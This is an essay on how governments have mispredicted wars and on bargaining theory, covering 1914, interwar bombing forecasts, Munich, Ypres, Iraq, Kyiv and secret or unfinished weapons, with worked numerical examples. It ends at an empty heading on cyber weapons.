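European general staffs had far more evidence in 1914 than those umpires would have had. Their observers had watched Russia and Japan fight with trenches and modern artillery less than ten years earlier, and newspapers had covered the Boer War and the Balkan Wars in detail. Many historians now doubt that governments went to war expecting only a few weeks of fighting. The story that they did, and got four years instead, made 1914 the standard example of a misprediction.

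### Who expected a short war?

The historian Lancelot Farrar popularised the idea of a "short-war illusion" in the 1970s, working mainly on Germany. In 1984 the political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera argued that European armies had also adopted a "cult of the offensive", an exaggerated faith in attacking. *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) explains that this faith is dangerous because states feel less secure when attack seems strong, so they react faster and more forcefully to threats. They also keep their plans more secret, which in the bargaining model means more private information.

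David Morgan-Owen sets out the revised view in *Imagined War* (2025), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Drawing on work by Stig Förster, William Mulligan and other historians, he argues that military leaders in all the major powers knew a long war was possible, and that many thought it likely. They planned fast offensives to avoid the long war they feared. Even the phrase "over by Christmas" became common only after the war had begun, as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

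Generals often say one thing in public and another in private, so it is useful to apply Ramsey's test and judge their beliefs by their actions. Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the German General Staff, inherited a plan from his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilising and then turn east against Russia. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), writes that Schlieffen was convinced this could work, while Moltke came to expect a long war whatever happened in France. Moltke removed the Netherlands from the invasion route so that a blockaded Germany could still import goods through a neutral neighbour. He also pressed for long-term stockpiles, but the War Ministry blocked them because it assumed that modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the first battles would give up.

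Moltke's decision to avoid Dutch territory, a precaution against a long war, made the July crisis more dangerous. The German army now had to pass through a narrow corridor in Belgium and seize the fortress of Liège almost immediately, which left diplomats less time.

It is less clear whether Joseph Joffre, the French commander, expected a quick victory when he attacked in Alsace-Lorraine in August 1914. Morgan-Owen argues that Joffre meant the attacks to pin down German troops while Russia attacked in the east, and that he expected a series of limited offensives to bring Germany to negotiate. But Joffre kept his intentions to himself, and the attacks are also consistent with a belief in a quick victory.

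Britain's mobilisation is stronger evidence that ministers expected a long war. The government began raising armies that could not be ready until well into 1915, and ministers hardly debated the decision. In mid-August Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, proposed building ships that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest. The Admiralty requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping. However, most of these measures came after Britain had entered the war, so they are better evidence of what ministers expected in August than of what they had assumed when they chose to fight.

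In Germany, Schlieffen's students and the War Ministry expected a short war, and some officials in France and Russia thought Britain could end it within four months by cutting off German trade. But no government had a single agreed forecast that events could prove wrong, and the two offices responsible for preparing the German army disagreed.

This makes 1914 a weaker example of misprediction than it used to be. Moltke took the possibility of a long war seriously, but in December 1912 he still wanted war "the sooner, the better". His staff calculated that by 1917 Russia would be too strong for Germany to beat. A government can expect a long war and still choose to fight. Suppose, for example, that it values a quick victory at 80, a long war at 10 and continued peace at 40. If *q* is the chance of a quick victory, war is worth 80*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so the government should fight only if *q*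 is above about 43%. If it expects its rival's growth to cut the value of peace to 20, the threshold falls to about 14%, at which a long war is six times as likely as a quick victory.

Fearon's model allows for wars like this one, caused by a shift in power. A better forecast of the war's length might not have stopped Moltke, but a better estimate of *q* or of Russia's growth might have. So might giving the civilians who made the decision a more honest account of the risks. According to Förster, as Morgan-Owen reports, German officers accepted the risk partly because their high social standing depended on the claim that they could deliver victory. Moltke's response was therefore a fearful gamble, though he took some precautions.

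The German navy was more confident and more clearly wrong. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had built a fleet to fight a decisive battle near the island of Heligoland, where he expected the British to keep a close blockade of the German coast. In 1912 the British began planning a distant blockade instead, in the Channel and off Scotland. In a 1913 wargame, the head of the German admiralty staff tested an attack on the British in their own waters, and the German fleet was destroyed. The navy never developed another plan for its battleships.

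### Bloch's deadlock

In the 1890s Ivan Bloch, a banker and railway financier from Russian Poland, predicted a long and ruinous war. He argued that magazine rifles, which fired faster and further than older ones, and smokeless powder, which hid the men firing, would let soldiers in trenches stop attackers who greatly outnumbered them. Both armies would dig in, neither would break through, and hunger and bankruptcy would decide the war. The 1899 English abridgement of his work, as quoted by Morgan-Owen, predicted "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations."

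Bloch was right about the trenches on the Western Front and right that the war would destroy political systems. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all collapsed during or soon after it. But he thought modern economies would break down much sooner than they did. Governments borrowed, rationed food and moved women into factories, and kept millions of men fighting for more than four years. The deadlock was also less complete than he expected. Armies in the east moved over hundreds of miles, and by 1918 both sides had found ways to break into trench lines in the west.

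His reasoning was more accurate about rifles than about societies. He could measure a rifle's range and rate of fire, but nobody had yet seen how much hardship an industrial population would accept, or how well a government could reorganise an economy around a war.

Professional soldiers paid some attention to the evidence about firepower. The German army added heavy artillery after studying the Russo-Japanese War. But the Japanese had won that war by attacking, despite immense losses, and Oliver Stein notes that their victory seemed to confirm the belief in the offensive. Bloch's supporters could point to the losses and his critics to the result, but the war did not test what would happen when several industrial powers fought for years.

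### Fifty casualties a ton

Between the wars, British officials worried more about bombers than about trenches. German air raids had killed 1,413 people in Britain in the First World War. Edgar Jones, in *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), attributes 836 of those deaths to the bomber campaign that began in May 1917. Planners wanted to know what a much larger air force would do.

Titmuss (1950), in *Problems of Social Policy*, an official history, reconstructed how they worked it out. His chapter *The Expected Attack* describes a calculation by the Air Staff, the RAF's planners, from sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff believed that the aircraft had dropped 21 tons of bombs:

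1,088 ÷ 21 ≈ 52.

They rounded this to fifty casualties a ton and assumed that a third of them would die. Two daylight raids on London had caused 121 casualties a ton, but the average for all the bombs dropped on Britain during the war was 16.

In 1924 the British Air Staff settled on an estimate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. The estimate of the tonnage an enemy could drop then rose faster than anyone revised that figure.

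| Date of estimate | Expected weight of bombs |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed that a bombing attack would last sixty days and estimated that it would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties per ton of bombs, those figures imply 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day. Most senior officials in the civil departments used the ratio of fifty even though they no longer knew where it had come from, according to *The Expected Consequences*, another of Titmuss's chapters. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home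 Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month.

Some assumptions were even more pessimistic. Airminded's *Repost*, by the historian Brett Holman, combines official figures from about 1938: 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons a day afterwards, and 24 deaths per ton. Over sixty days, that would mean more than a million deaths.

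German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the Second World War. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* estimates that a ton of bombs dropped on a large city at night caused 15 to 20 casualties, four or five of them fatal.

Part of the error was in the data. A later official history put the weight of bombs in the sixteen raids at about 24.5 tons. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. With these corrections the ratio is

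(1,088 − 158) ÷ 24.5 ≈ 38.

Planners could reasonably have kept casualties from British shells in their estimate, since British guns would fire in the next war too. The corrected figure is still about twice the actual one.

The Air Staff's sample was also tiny. Its data covered 1,088 casualties but only sixteen raids, and people hit in the same raid are not independent observations. Two of the raids caused more than 40% of the casualties, and a disaster at one printing works accounted for 123 of them.

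The larger mistake was to treat the ratio as a constant, a structural model error that better estimates of German bomb loads could not reduce. Casualties per ton depended on population density. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in districts with more than forty people to the acre, and about 3 where there were fewer than five. Officials knew that people would leave, but in the casualty forecast they used the same multiplier of fifty for the sixtieth day as for the first. Churchill had told Parliament in 1934 that bombing would drive three or four million Londoners into the countryside, and the police later asked for 17,000 troops to help control the exodus.

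The forecast also assumed that Germany would attack immediately and at full strength. The bombers did not come in force until September 1940, and piloted aircraft dropped less on London in the entire war than the forecast had predicted for the first fortnight.

Better evidence appeared before the war. In 1938 the Home Office raised its ratio to 72 casualties a ton after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole Spanish Civil War, in which 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties a ton, very close to the rate in British cities later. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments concerned had seen the new figures, or what they made of them.

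There was even less evidence for the fear of mass panic. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the official figures meant three or four million cases in six months. Titmuss found little basis for such fears except instinct. A professor of psychiatry in Barcelona had reported no marked increase in acute mental illness there, and morale in Britain did not collapse.

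The government had estimated the damage to houses but had thought too little about where the survivors would live. For every civilian killed, about 35 lost the use of their homes, and the number of homeless people took the authorities by surprise.

Even a forecast that seems to come true may be wrong. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood calculated what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. After the heavy raid on the city that November, a government publication claimed that the results had exactly confirmed their forecast. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers had taken part and had dropped half the bombs the scientists assumed. If the total damage and casualties matched the forecast, each bomb had done about twice as much harm as predicted.

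### The forecast at Munich

On 28 September 1938, with Hitler threatening to invade Czechoslovakia, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told Parliament that the situation had "no parallel since 1914" (Hansard, 1938). Workers were digging trenches in London's parks to serve as air raid shelters. Two days later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Czech borderlands.

The historian Uri Bialer studied how far fear of bombing influenced this policy. According to Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), a review of his book, ministers largely shared the public's fear, and by the start of 1937 the official view was that any war with Germany would begin with an attempted knock-out blow from the air. Bialer thought the preoccupation went "beyond the bounds of rational reflections". Churchill, who opposed the Munich agreement, later wrote that ministers had to imagine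 frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler.

The forecast clearly encouraged restraint, but it is hard to say how much. Richard Evans, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement*, lists several constraints on British policy, including the fear of bombing and the public's memory of 1914–18. The RAF also had good reasons to want more time. The Air Ministry admitted in a report, quoted in Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, that home defence units were not well prepared. Even with an accurate casualty ratio, a minister might therefore have preferred to wait.

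In the bargaining model, a government that overestimates the cost of war is easier both to keep at peace and to exploit. In the original example, B would let A have no more than 60 of the 100. If B believes war would cost it 40 instead of 10, it will give up as much as 90 to avoid war. In September 1938 a senior German air force commander, Hellmuth Felmy, advised that his forces did not have the means to defeat Britain from the air. The German leadership thus knew of a weakness that the British did not know about, and had good reason to leave them afraid.

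Chamberlain's government responded cautiously, but it based that caution on a very confident extrapolation from sixteen raids. It might have bargained differently if ministers had been told that the number of dead could plausibly be a tenth of the estimate. Fear of bombing also led the government to spend more on protection. According to The National Archives' *Extract from War Cabinet Minutes concerning civil defence, November 1939*, spending on air raid precautions rose from £9.5 million in 1937–38 to £51 million as preparations sped up after the crisis. Shelters and evacuation then saved lives, so deaths fell short of the forecast partly because people had acted on it.

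### Gas at Ypres

Militaries can also underestimate a new weapon. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. Two French divisions, one of them made up largely of soldiers from North Africa, fled, leaving a gap several miles wide in a front that had hardly moved for months.

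The Germans advanced about two miles and stopped. They had few reserves nearby to send through the gap, some of their soldiers were wary of walking into their own gas, and night was falling. Erich von Falkenhayn, who had replaced Moltke, wanted mainly to try out the gas and to distract attention from the transfer of troops to the Eastern Front. He had some reason to doubt the gas, since German tear gas shells had failed against the Russians in the cold of January and the troops at Ypres had waited days for a favourable wind.

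Suppose, with invented numbers, that committing the reserves gains 100 if the gas works and loses 40 if it fails, and that the commander gives it a 20% chance of working. The expected result is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 = −12, so holding them back looks sensible. Once the gas has worked, he might raise its chance of working again to 90%. But by then the enemy expects it and has masks, so success might gain only 10 instead of 100, and the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5.

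This is roughly what happened. Within days, Allied soldiers were protecting themselves with wet cloths and improvised pads, and later with proper masks. Chlorine never again opened such a gap on the Western Front. In September the British released their own gas at Loos, and in places the wind blew it back over them.

Before the chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, the Germans could have measured how the gas spreads and what it does to the lungs. It was much harder to learn whether two divisions would run from it, because a realistic test needed soldiers who did not know what was coming. Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, was cautious about the weapon. The Allies had less excuse for their surprise. About a week before the attack, a German deserter had described the cylinders to the French and shown them a protective pad, but Allied commanders took few precautions and carried on as if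 the next attack would be like the last.

### Iraq in 1991

Before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, American forecasters knew a great deal about the Iraqi army. It was one of the largest in the world, had fought Iran for eight years, and had dug in behind minefields. Published forecasts of American losses varied widely, and many ran into the thousands or tens of thousands. The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, made an often-quoted forecast of 45,000 American casualties, including 10,000 dead.

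About 150 Americans died in combat, so the forecast of 10,000 was more than sixty times too high, a much larger error than the British one about casualties per ton. Iraq had fought Iran over ground that both sides could see and reach. In 1991 it faced precision bombing and tanks whose crews could find targets in the dark and hit them from beyond the range of Iraqi guns. Many Iraqi soldiers surrendered or fled, and units that fought often made basic mistakes. Their record against Iran had not shown how they would perform against such an opponent.

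The American government took the danger seriously and still attacked. It sent more than half a million troops and bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks before starting a ground campaign that lasted 100 hours. This caution probably helped make the forecasts wrong. They might have been more accurate if the Americans had attacked early, while Iraqi defences were intact.

Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi leader, also expected the Americans to suffer heavily. In July 1990 he told their ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. In the bargaining model, a settlement should be easier when both sides expect heavy losses from a war. But Saddam extrapolated confidently from the American withdrawal from Vietnam and seems to have concluded that the United States would back down. The American government thought the war was worth the risk of heavy losses, and it prepared for a worse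 war than the one it fought.

### Kyiv in 2022

The United States correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in February 2022, but was much less accurate about how the invasion would go. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress early that month that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and many analysts outside government also expected a quick Russian victory. The Russian advance stalled outside the capital, and by early April Russia had withdrawn its forces from the area.

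The forecasters had good information about Russian tanks, aircraft and missiles, and Russia had far more of them than Ukraine. They knew much less about how well Russian units could supply themselves and work together in an invasion of that size, or how hard Ukrainians would fight. Many also expected Russian cyber operations to achieve more than they did. The Afghan government's collapse in August 2021, which was much faster than American officials had predicted, may also have misled them by making another sudden collapse easier to imagine. How hard the defenders would fight was also unknown in CSIS's Taiwan games.

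Russian leaders shared much of the American forecast but acted on it very differently. They had met little organised resistance when they seized Crimea in 2014, and they sent columns towards Kyiv as if they expected the same again. They extrapolated confidently, although their side would lose the most if they were wrong. Western governments were more cautious. The United States moved its diplomats out of Kyiv and offered to help President Volodymyr Zelensky leave. Before the invasion, Western countries sent mostly light weapons, such as shoulder-fired missiles, partly because they feared provoking Russia and partly because they doubted that Ukraine's army would survive long enough to use heavier ones.

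A more accurate forecast in Moscow might have prevented the invasion or at least changed the plan. Some of the evidence was available, since Ukraine had fought Russian-backed forces in the east for eight years and rebuilt its army. But Ukrainian leaders could not easily have proved that they would stay and fight, any more than Japan could prove its strength in 1904. The Ukrainian leaders themselves may not have been certain how many citizens would join them.

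## Whether an untested capability deters or invites attack

A state with an untested weapon may be unable to prove its strength, as Ukraine's leaders were before Russia's invasion. A rival that underrates the weapon may attack or refuse a reasonable settlement. If the rival rates the weapon highly but thinks it is still being built, it may attack before the weapon is ready.

A weapon is more dangerous when the two sides disagree about how strong it makes its owner. A finished weapon that both sides understood perfectly would only move the bargaining range.

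### Best cases and worst cases

In the earlier invented example, the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. If all anyone knows about A's chance of winning is that it lies between 30% and 70%, the outcome depends on how each side handles its ignorance.

| A plans for | B plans for | A demands at least | B offers at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst case | 20 | 80 |
| Worst case | Best case | 20 | 40 |
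| Best case | Worst case | 60 | 80 |
| Best case | Best case | 60 | 40 |

Any share for A between 20 and 80 is better than war for both sides if they plan for the worst, as under the maxmin rule, but no settlement is acceptable to both if they plan for the best.

More generally, let *p*<sub>A</sub> be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let *p*<sub>B</sub> be B's estimate of A's chance. A demands at least *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> and B offers at most *p*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so they can settle only if

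*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Settlement fails when the estimates differ by more than the combined losses from war, here 20 percentage points. If each side expected to lose 30 in the war instead of 10, even two governments planning for the best could agree on a share for A between 40 and 60.

One cautious side is enough to prevent war, but that side gets a worse deal. When A plans for the worst and B for the best, A gets no more than 40, the least it would have accepted if both had thought the odds were even. Governments therefore have a reason to appear more confident than they are.

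### Same facts, different estimates

Fearon traces such gaps to private information, following the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with the same information should reach the same probability. A rational government knows that its rival has private information too, so it should trust its own estimate less, which should narrow the gap. The gap lasts only because each side also has reasons to hide or misstate what it knows.

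Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, restates an objection he first published in 2000. He argues that thoughtful experts who study the same rich information routinely expect different things because they have different theories of how the world works. He traces Fearon's position to rational expectations, an approach in macroeconomics that assumes people know the correct model of the economy. As the economist Thomas Sargent put it, "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Kirshner thinks that leaders have no such model of war, so they would still guess differently even with complete information.

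The dispute depends on the common-prior assumption, under which everyone in a game starts with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world, and any later disagreement comes from what each has learned. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped this assumption in a 2004 article. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam 2006) describes their model, in which two nations have different priors about which of them would win a fight to the finish. The optimist and the skeptic who watched the test firings disagreed in the same way.

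Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that disagreement can arise without different priors. They use Smith and Stam's example of two countries watching a new weapon in somebody else's war. Suppose there are six equally likely situations, A would beat B only in situations 1 and 2, and the true situation is 2. Through their training and experience, A's officers have ruled out everything except 2 and 6, so A puts its chance of winning at one half. B's officers have narrowed the list to 2, 5 and 6, so B puts A's chance at one third. Then both countries see something in the foreign war that rules out 6. A is now certain that it would win, while B puts A's chance at one half. The same new information has widened the gap between their estimates from 17 percentage points to 50.

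An honest conversation would close this gap. If B learned that A was certain, B could rule out situation 5 and would agree with A. Fey and Ramsay point out that rational states with a common prior will not fight a wasteful war if it is common knowledge that one side must lose and that a better settlement exists. The condition is hard to meet. A would claim to be certain whatever its officers had concluded, so B has no reason to believe it. Also, one side can start a war without the other's consent, whereas a bet requires both sides to agree.

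Fey and Ramsay then ask what a difference in priors could consist of. Education, culture and experience are all kinds of information, and nations with a common prior can still have different information. If nothing else is left, they argue, explaining war by different priors is close to saying that nations fight because they like to.

Lack of data is one reason two sides may disagree about whether an untested weapon would work. The case for assuming a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities, is strongest where a long record has already brought different views together, as with house fires. An untested weapon has no such record, and the rules of consistent choice do not determine which probabilities to start with.

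Suppose a weapon has to reach its target, break through the roof and explode. Two analysts have the same facts and no idea whether it will work. One puts the chance of success at 50%. The other gives each of the three steps an even chance and gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If the war depends entirely on this weapon, and A trusts the first analyst while B trusts the second, A's and B's estimates are 37.5 points apart and they cannot settle.

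More capable analysts would notice that the answer depends on how they divide the problem. They might then settle on intermediate answers, but not necessarily the same ones. Kirshner is therefore more persuasive about first uses than about contests with a long history. His evidence from disagreements among experts is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can rarely check that the experts had the same information.

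Fey and Ramsay's complaint still applies to scholars who infer different priors from the outbreak of war. Different priors help explain a war only if there is separate evidence of what each side believed beforehand, such as war plans, budgets or secret estimates.

### Proving strength without losing it

A state that knows its weapon works may be unable to demonstrate this. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after an enemy learns about it, with a clandestine capability, which may stop working altogether because it exploits a weakness the enemy could repair. Demonstrating such a capability may show the enemy what to repair. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter attack and tells nobody about it.

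A worked example shows when a demonstration is worth the risk. A's secret weapon raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and B, which has never heard of it, believes in even odds. War is worth 60 to A, and B will offer no more than 60, so there is no room for a deal. If A demonstrates the weapon, the bargaining range becomes 60 to 80. Assume the two split the difference, so that A gets 70. But B might find a countermeasure before they sign, which would return A to even odds and a share of 50. If *k* is the chance of a countermeasure, A can expect

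70(1 − *k*) + 50*k* = 70 − 20*k*

from demonstrating. This beats fighting as long as *k* is below one half. If A also has a second weapon that would keep its chance at 60%, a countermeasure costs it only 10, and A should demonstrate unless the countermeasure is certain.

In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), Green and Long also argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the enemy may struggle to respond. Their case study is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines, which Long describes in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s, the United States thought that tracking gave it uniquely good warning of a major war and that the Soviets could easily fix the weakness it exploited. So it kept the capability secret until the spy John Walker and his accomplices gave it away. The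 Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them.

By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability, and its admirals spoke about it openly to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet submarines. Long thinks the disclosure was fairly effective in shaping the competition. Some of his evidence comes from interviews with former American policymakers, who may overrate a policy they took part in.

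Long sees less use for disclosure in a crisis, because a rival that backs down over territory can repair the weakness and return two years later. States still disclose capabilities in crises, and Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons they might: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Disclosure can also help other countries copy a technology. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*.

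Deception can help a state partly avoid this dilemma, if the state can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that it had stealth aircraft and allegedly fed them false technical details. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long think the deception may have helped, but the same result would follow if stealth was simply hard to counter.

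Governments that know a weapons test can be faked have reason to doubt even a successful demonstration. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the case of the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. The programme had a secret plan to set off an explosion on the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think they had seen a hit. A later GAO investigation found that the early interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work, and that the programme had dropped the plan before its successful test.

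Secrecy can also prevent realistic practice, and Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users never get that practice. The Mark 14 torpedo's secret exploder is an example. Holmes adds that appearances can mislead rivals in peacetime. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships had better weapons hidden inside their hulls.

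A weapon that depends on surprise also gives its owner a reason to strike first. Suppose A wins 65% of the time if it attacks by surprise but only 40% if B attacks first, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of what they are disputing. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 55%, and B only if A gets no more than 50%, so no division satisfies both. They would both prefer some division to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to cause war alone, and that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He expects them more often to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

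### Doubt as a deterrent

Some states deliberately leave their rivals guessing. In 2008 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström published a model of a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. With invented numbers, suppose that a larger power would gain 30 by attacking the small one if it is unarmed, and lose 50 if it is armed. If *q* is the chance that it is armed, attacking is worth

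30(1 − *q*) − 50*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below 37.5%. A larger power that puts *q* at one half will leave the small power alone.

Ambiguity about whether a small power has weapons can keep it safe even if it has none. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that ambiguity can substitute for arming, so the larger power may also benefit from it. If inspectors could always expose an unarmed state, that state would have a stronger reason to arm.

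This protection has limits. If every small power relied on ambiguity and none armed, larger powers would eventually realise that *q* was close to zero. The deterrent also works only if the rival thinks that any weapons the small power has are ready for use.

### Attacking before the weapon is finished

A weapon that is still under construction can be more dangerous to its owner than no weapon. Suppose A and B dispute a territory that produces 100 a year for two years. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner keeps everything the territory produces from then on. A has a 30% chance of winning this year, but a new weapon will raise its chance to 70% next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, A can give it at most the full 100 this year. Next year A will be strong enough to leave B only what B could get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Waiting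 is therefore worth at most 120 to B, so B attacks now.

Both sides would do better with a deal that gave B 70 in each year. B would get 140 instead of 130, and A would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war. But A cannot bind itself to honour the deal next year. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it arises even though the two sides agree about the odds in both years. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack.

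The weapon may fail, in which case A's chance stays at 30% and B can get 60 next year. If B thinks the weapon will work with probability *w*, waiting is worth up to 160 − 40*w* to B, so B attacks only if *w* is above 75%. If A offers B 90 this year instead of 100, the threshold falls to 50%. B is more likely to attack if it thinks the weapon is promising, and A can protect itself by making large concessions or by convincing B that the weapon will fail.

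A state has reason to play down an unfinished weapon and talk up a finished one. Its rival knows this and may believe neither claim. Fearon suggests that the rising state could instead give up or limit the source of its new strength, but its rival would need to be able to verify this.

In June 1981, Israel preventively bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started up. Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme, so the attack may have delayed Iraq less than it seemed to. The American strike on Fordow in 2025 was also preventive. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state about to build superintelligent AI.

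### Boasts, opacity and Iraq

Khrushchev's missile boasts, Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons and the 2003 invasion of Iraq are standard examples in debates about ambiguity, partly because their outcomes were striking. Historians are less likely to notice a case in which ambiguity prevented an attack. Gartzke objects more fundamentally that if war depends on what nobody could have observed, explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A few famous cases can refute the claim that ambiguity always deters or always provokes, and can show how each effect might come about, but they can't show how often it does.

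After launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning them out like sausages. Some American forecasters predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was lower.

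In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave Berlin within six months, but they stayed despite his boasts. The boasts did help to provoke an arms race. An article from the Naval Submarine League attributes the faster production of American missile systems to Sputnik, the imaginary missile gap and Khrushchev's pronouncements. In the bargaining example, planning for the worst case makes a government more willing to concede. The Americans had also planned for the worst case, but they built weapons of their own instead of conceding because they had time to do so.

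It is harder to say whether the boasts deterred an attack, because there is little sign that the United States intended one. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) notes that little direct evidence of Soviet aims had appeared. If Khrushchev mainly wanted to hide his weakness for a few years, he may have thought the policy succeeded.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although most outside experts think it had assembled a crude device by the war of June 1967. Since the 1960s its leaders have repeatedly said that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Israel still did not confirm that it had them after a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the Dimona nuclear complex in 1986.

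Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had threatened a preventive war if Israel built a bomb. Egyptian aircraft flew over the Dimona reactor in May 1967, and historians disagree about how much the reactor mattered to the crisis that followed. Israel's silence about the programme may have protected it while it was most vulnerable, by making it easier for Nasser not to act on his threat. It also let the United States avoid choosing openly between accepting an Israeli bomb and punishing an ally.

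Israel's bomb has a mixed record as a deterrent. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, though they aimed mainly at land that Israel had occupied in 1967. Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991 but used conventional warheads, even though it had chemical weapons. Fear of Israel's bomb might explain why these attacks were limited. But Egypt's army also had good military reasons to stay close to its air defences, and Iraq had to consider how the United States would respond.

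Iraq's own ambiguity about its weapons ended much worse. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping full records, so it could not later prove what it had destroyed. UN inspectors left in December 1998 and returned only in November 2002. By then many governments believed that Iraq still had such weapons and might be rebuilding its nuclear programme.

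Inspections can only slowly undo a belief like this. Suppose a government is 80% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that a round of inspections would miss them half the time. After one round that finds nothing, the probability is

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%.

Two more rounds of searches that found nothing would bring the figure to 33%, but only if each round had an independent chance of finding the weapons. If Iraq had one excellent hiding place, repeated searches elsewhere would provide very little evidence about whether the weapons existed.

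The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Debs and Monteiro argue that this could happen even if both sides were rational. In their theory, if a state's rival could see it arming, the threat of attack could be enough to prevent it from doing so, and there would be no war. But because a state can arm in secret, the threat may not work, and a rational rival may attack a state that never armed.

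The political scientist David Lake sees more room for misperception in the Iraq War than Debs and Monteiro do, and he thinks the war calls for more attention to how leaders reason. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, he says that he agrees with them far more than he disagrees, but he objects that they turn a commitment problem into an information problem. In *What Caused the Iraq War*, Debs and Monteiro concede that their account leaves out many features of the case, as any useful theory must.

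Both accounts fit the invasion, so the better test is how the American government treated new evidence. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The government's stated confidence did not fall, which counts against a purely rational explanation. President George W. Bush had said the previous October that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. He judged waiting by its worst case, but his planners were much more hopeful about the war and expected to bring most of the troops home within months.

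Saddam Hussein long doubted that the Americans would march to Baghdad, because they had stopped short of it in 1991. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran and had not wanted it to learn how weak Iraq had become. Proving to the United States that he had no weapons of mass destruction would also have revealed that weakness to Iran.

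## Cyber weapons that cannot be fully tested before use

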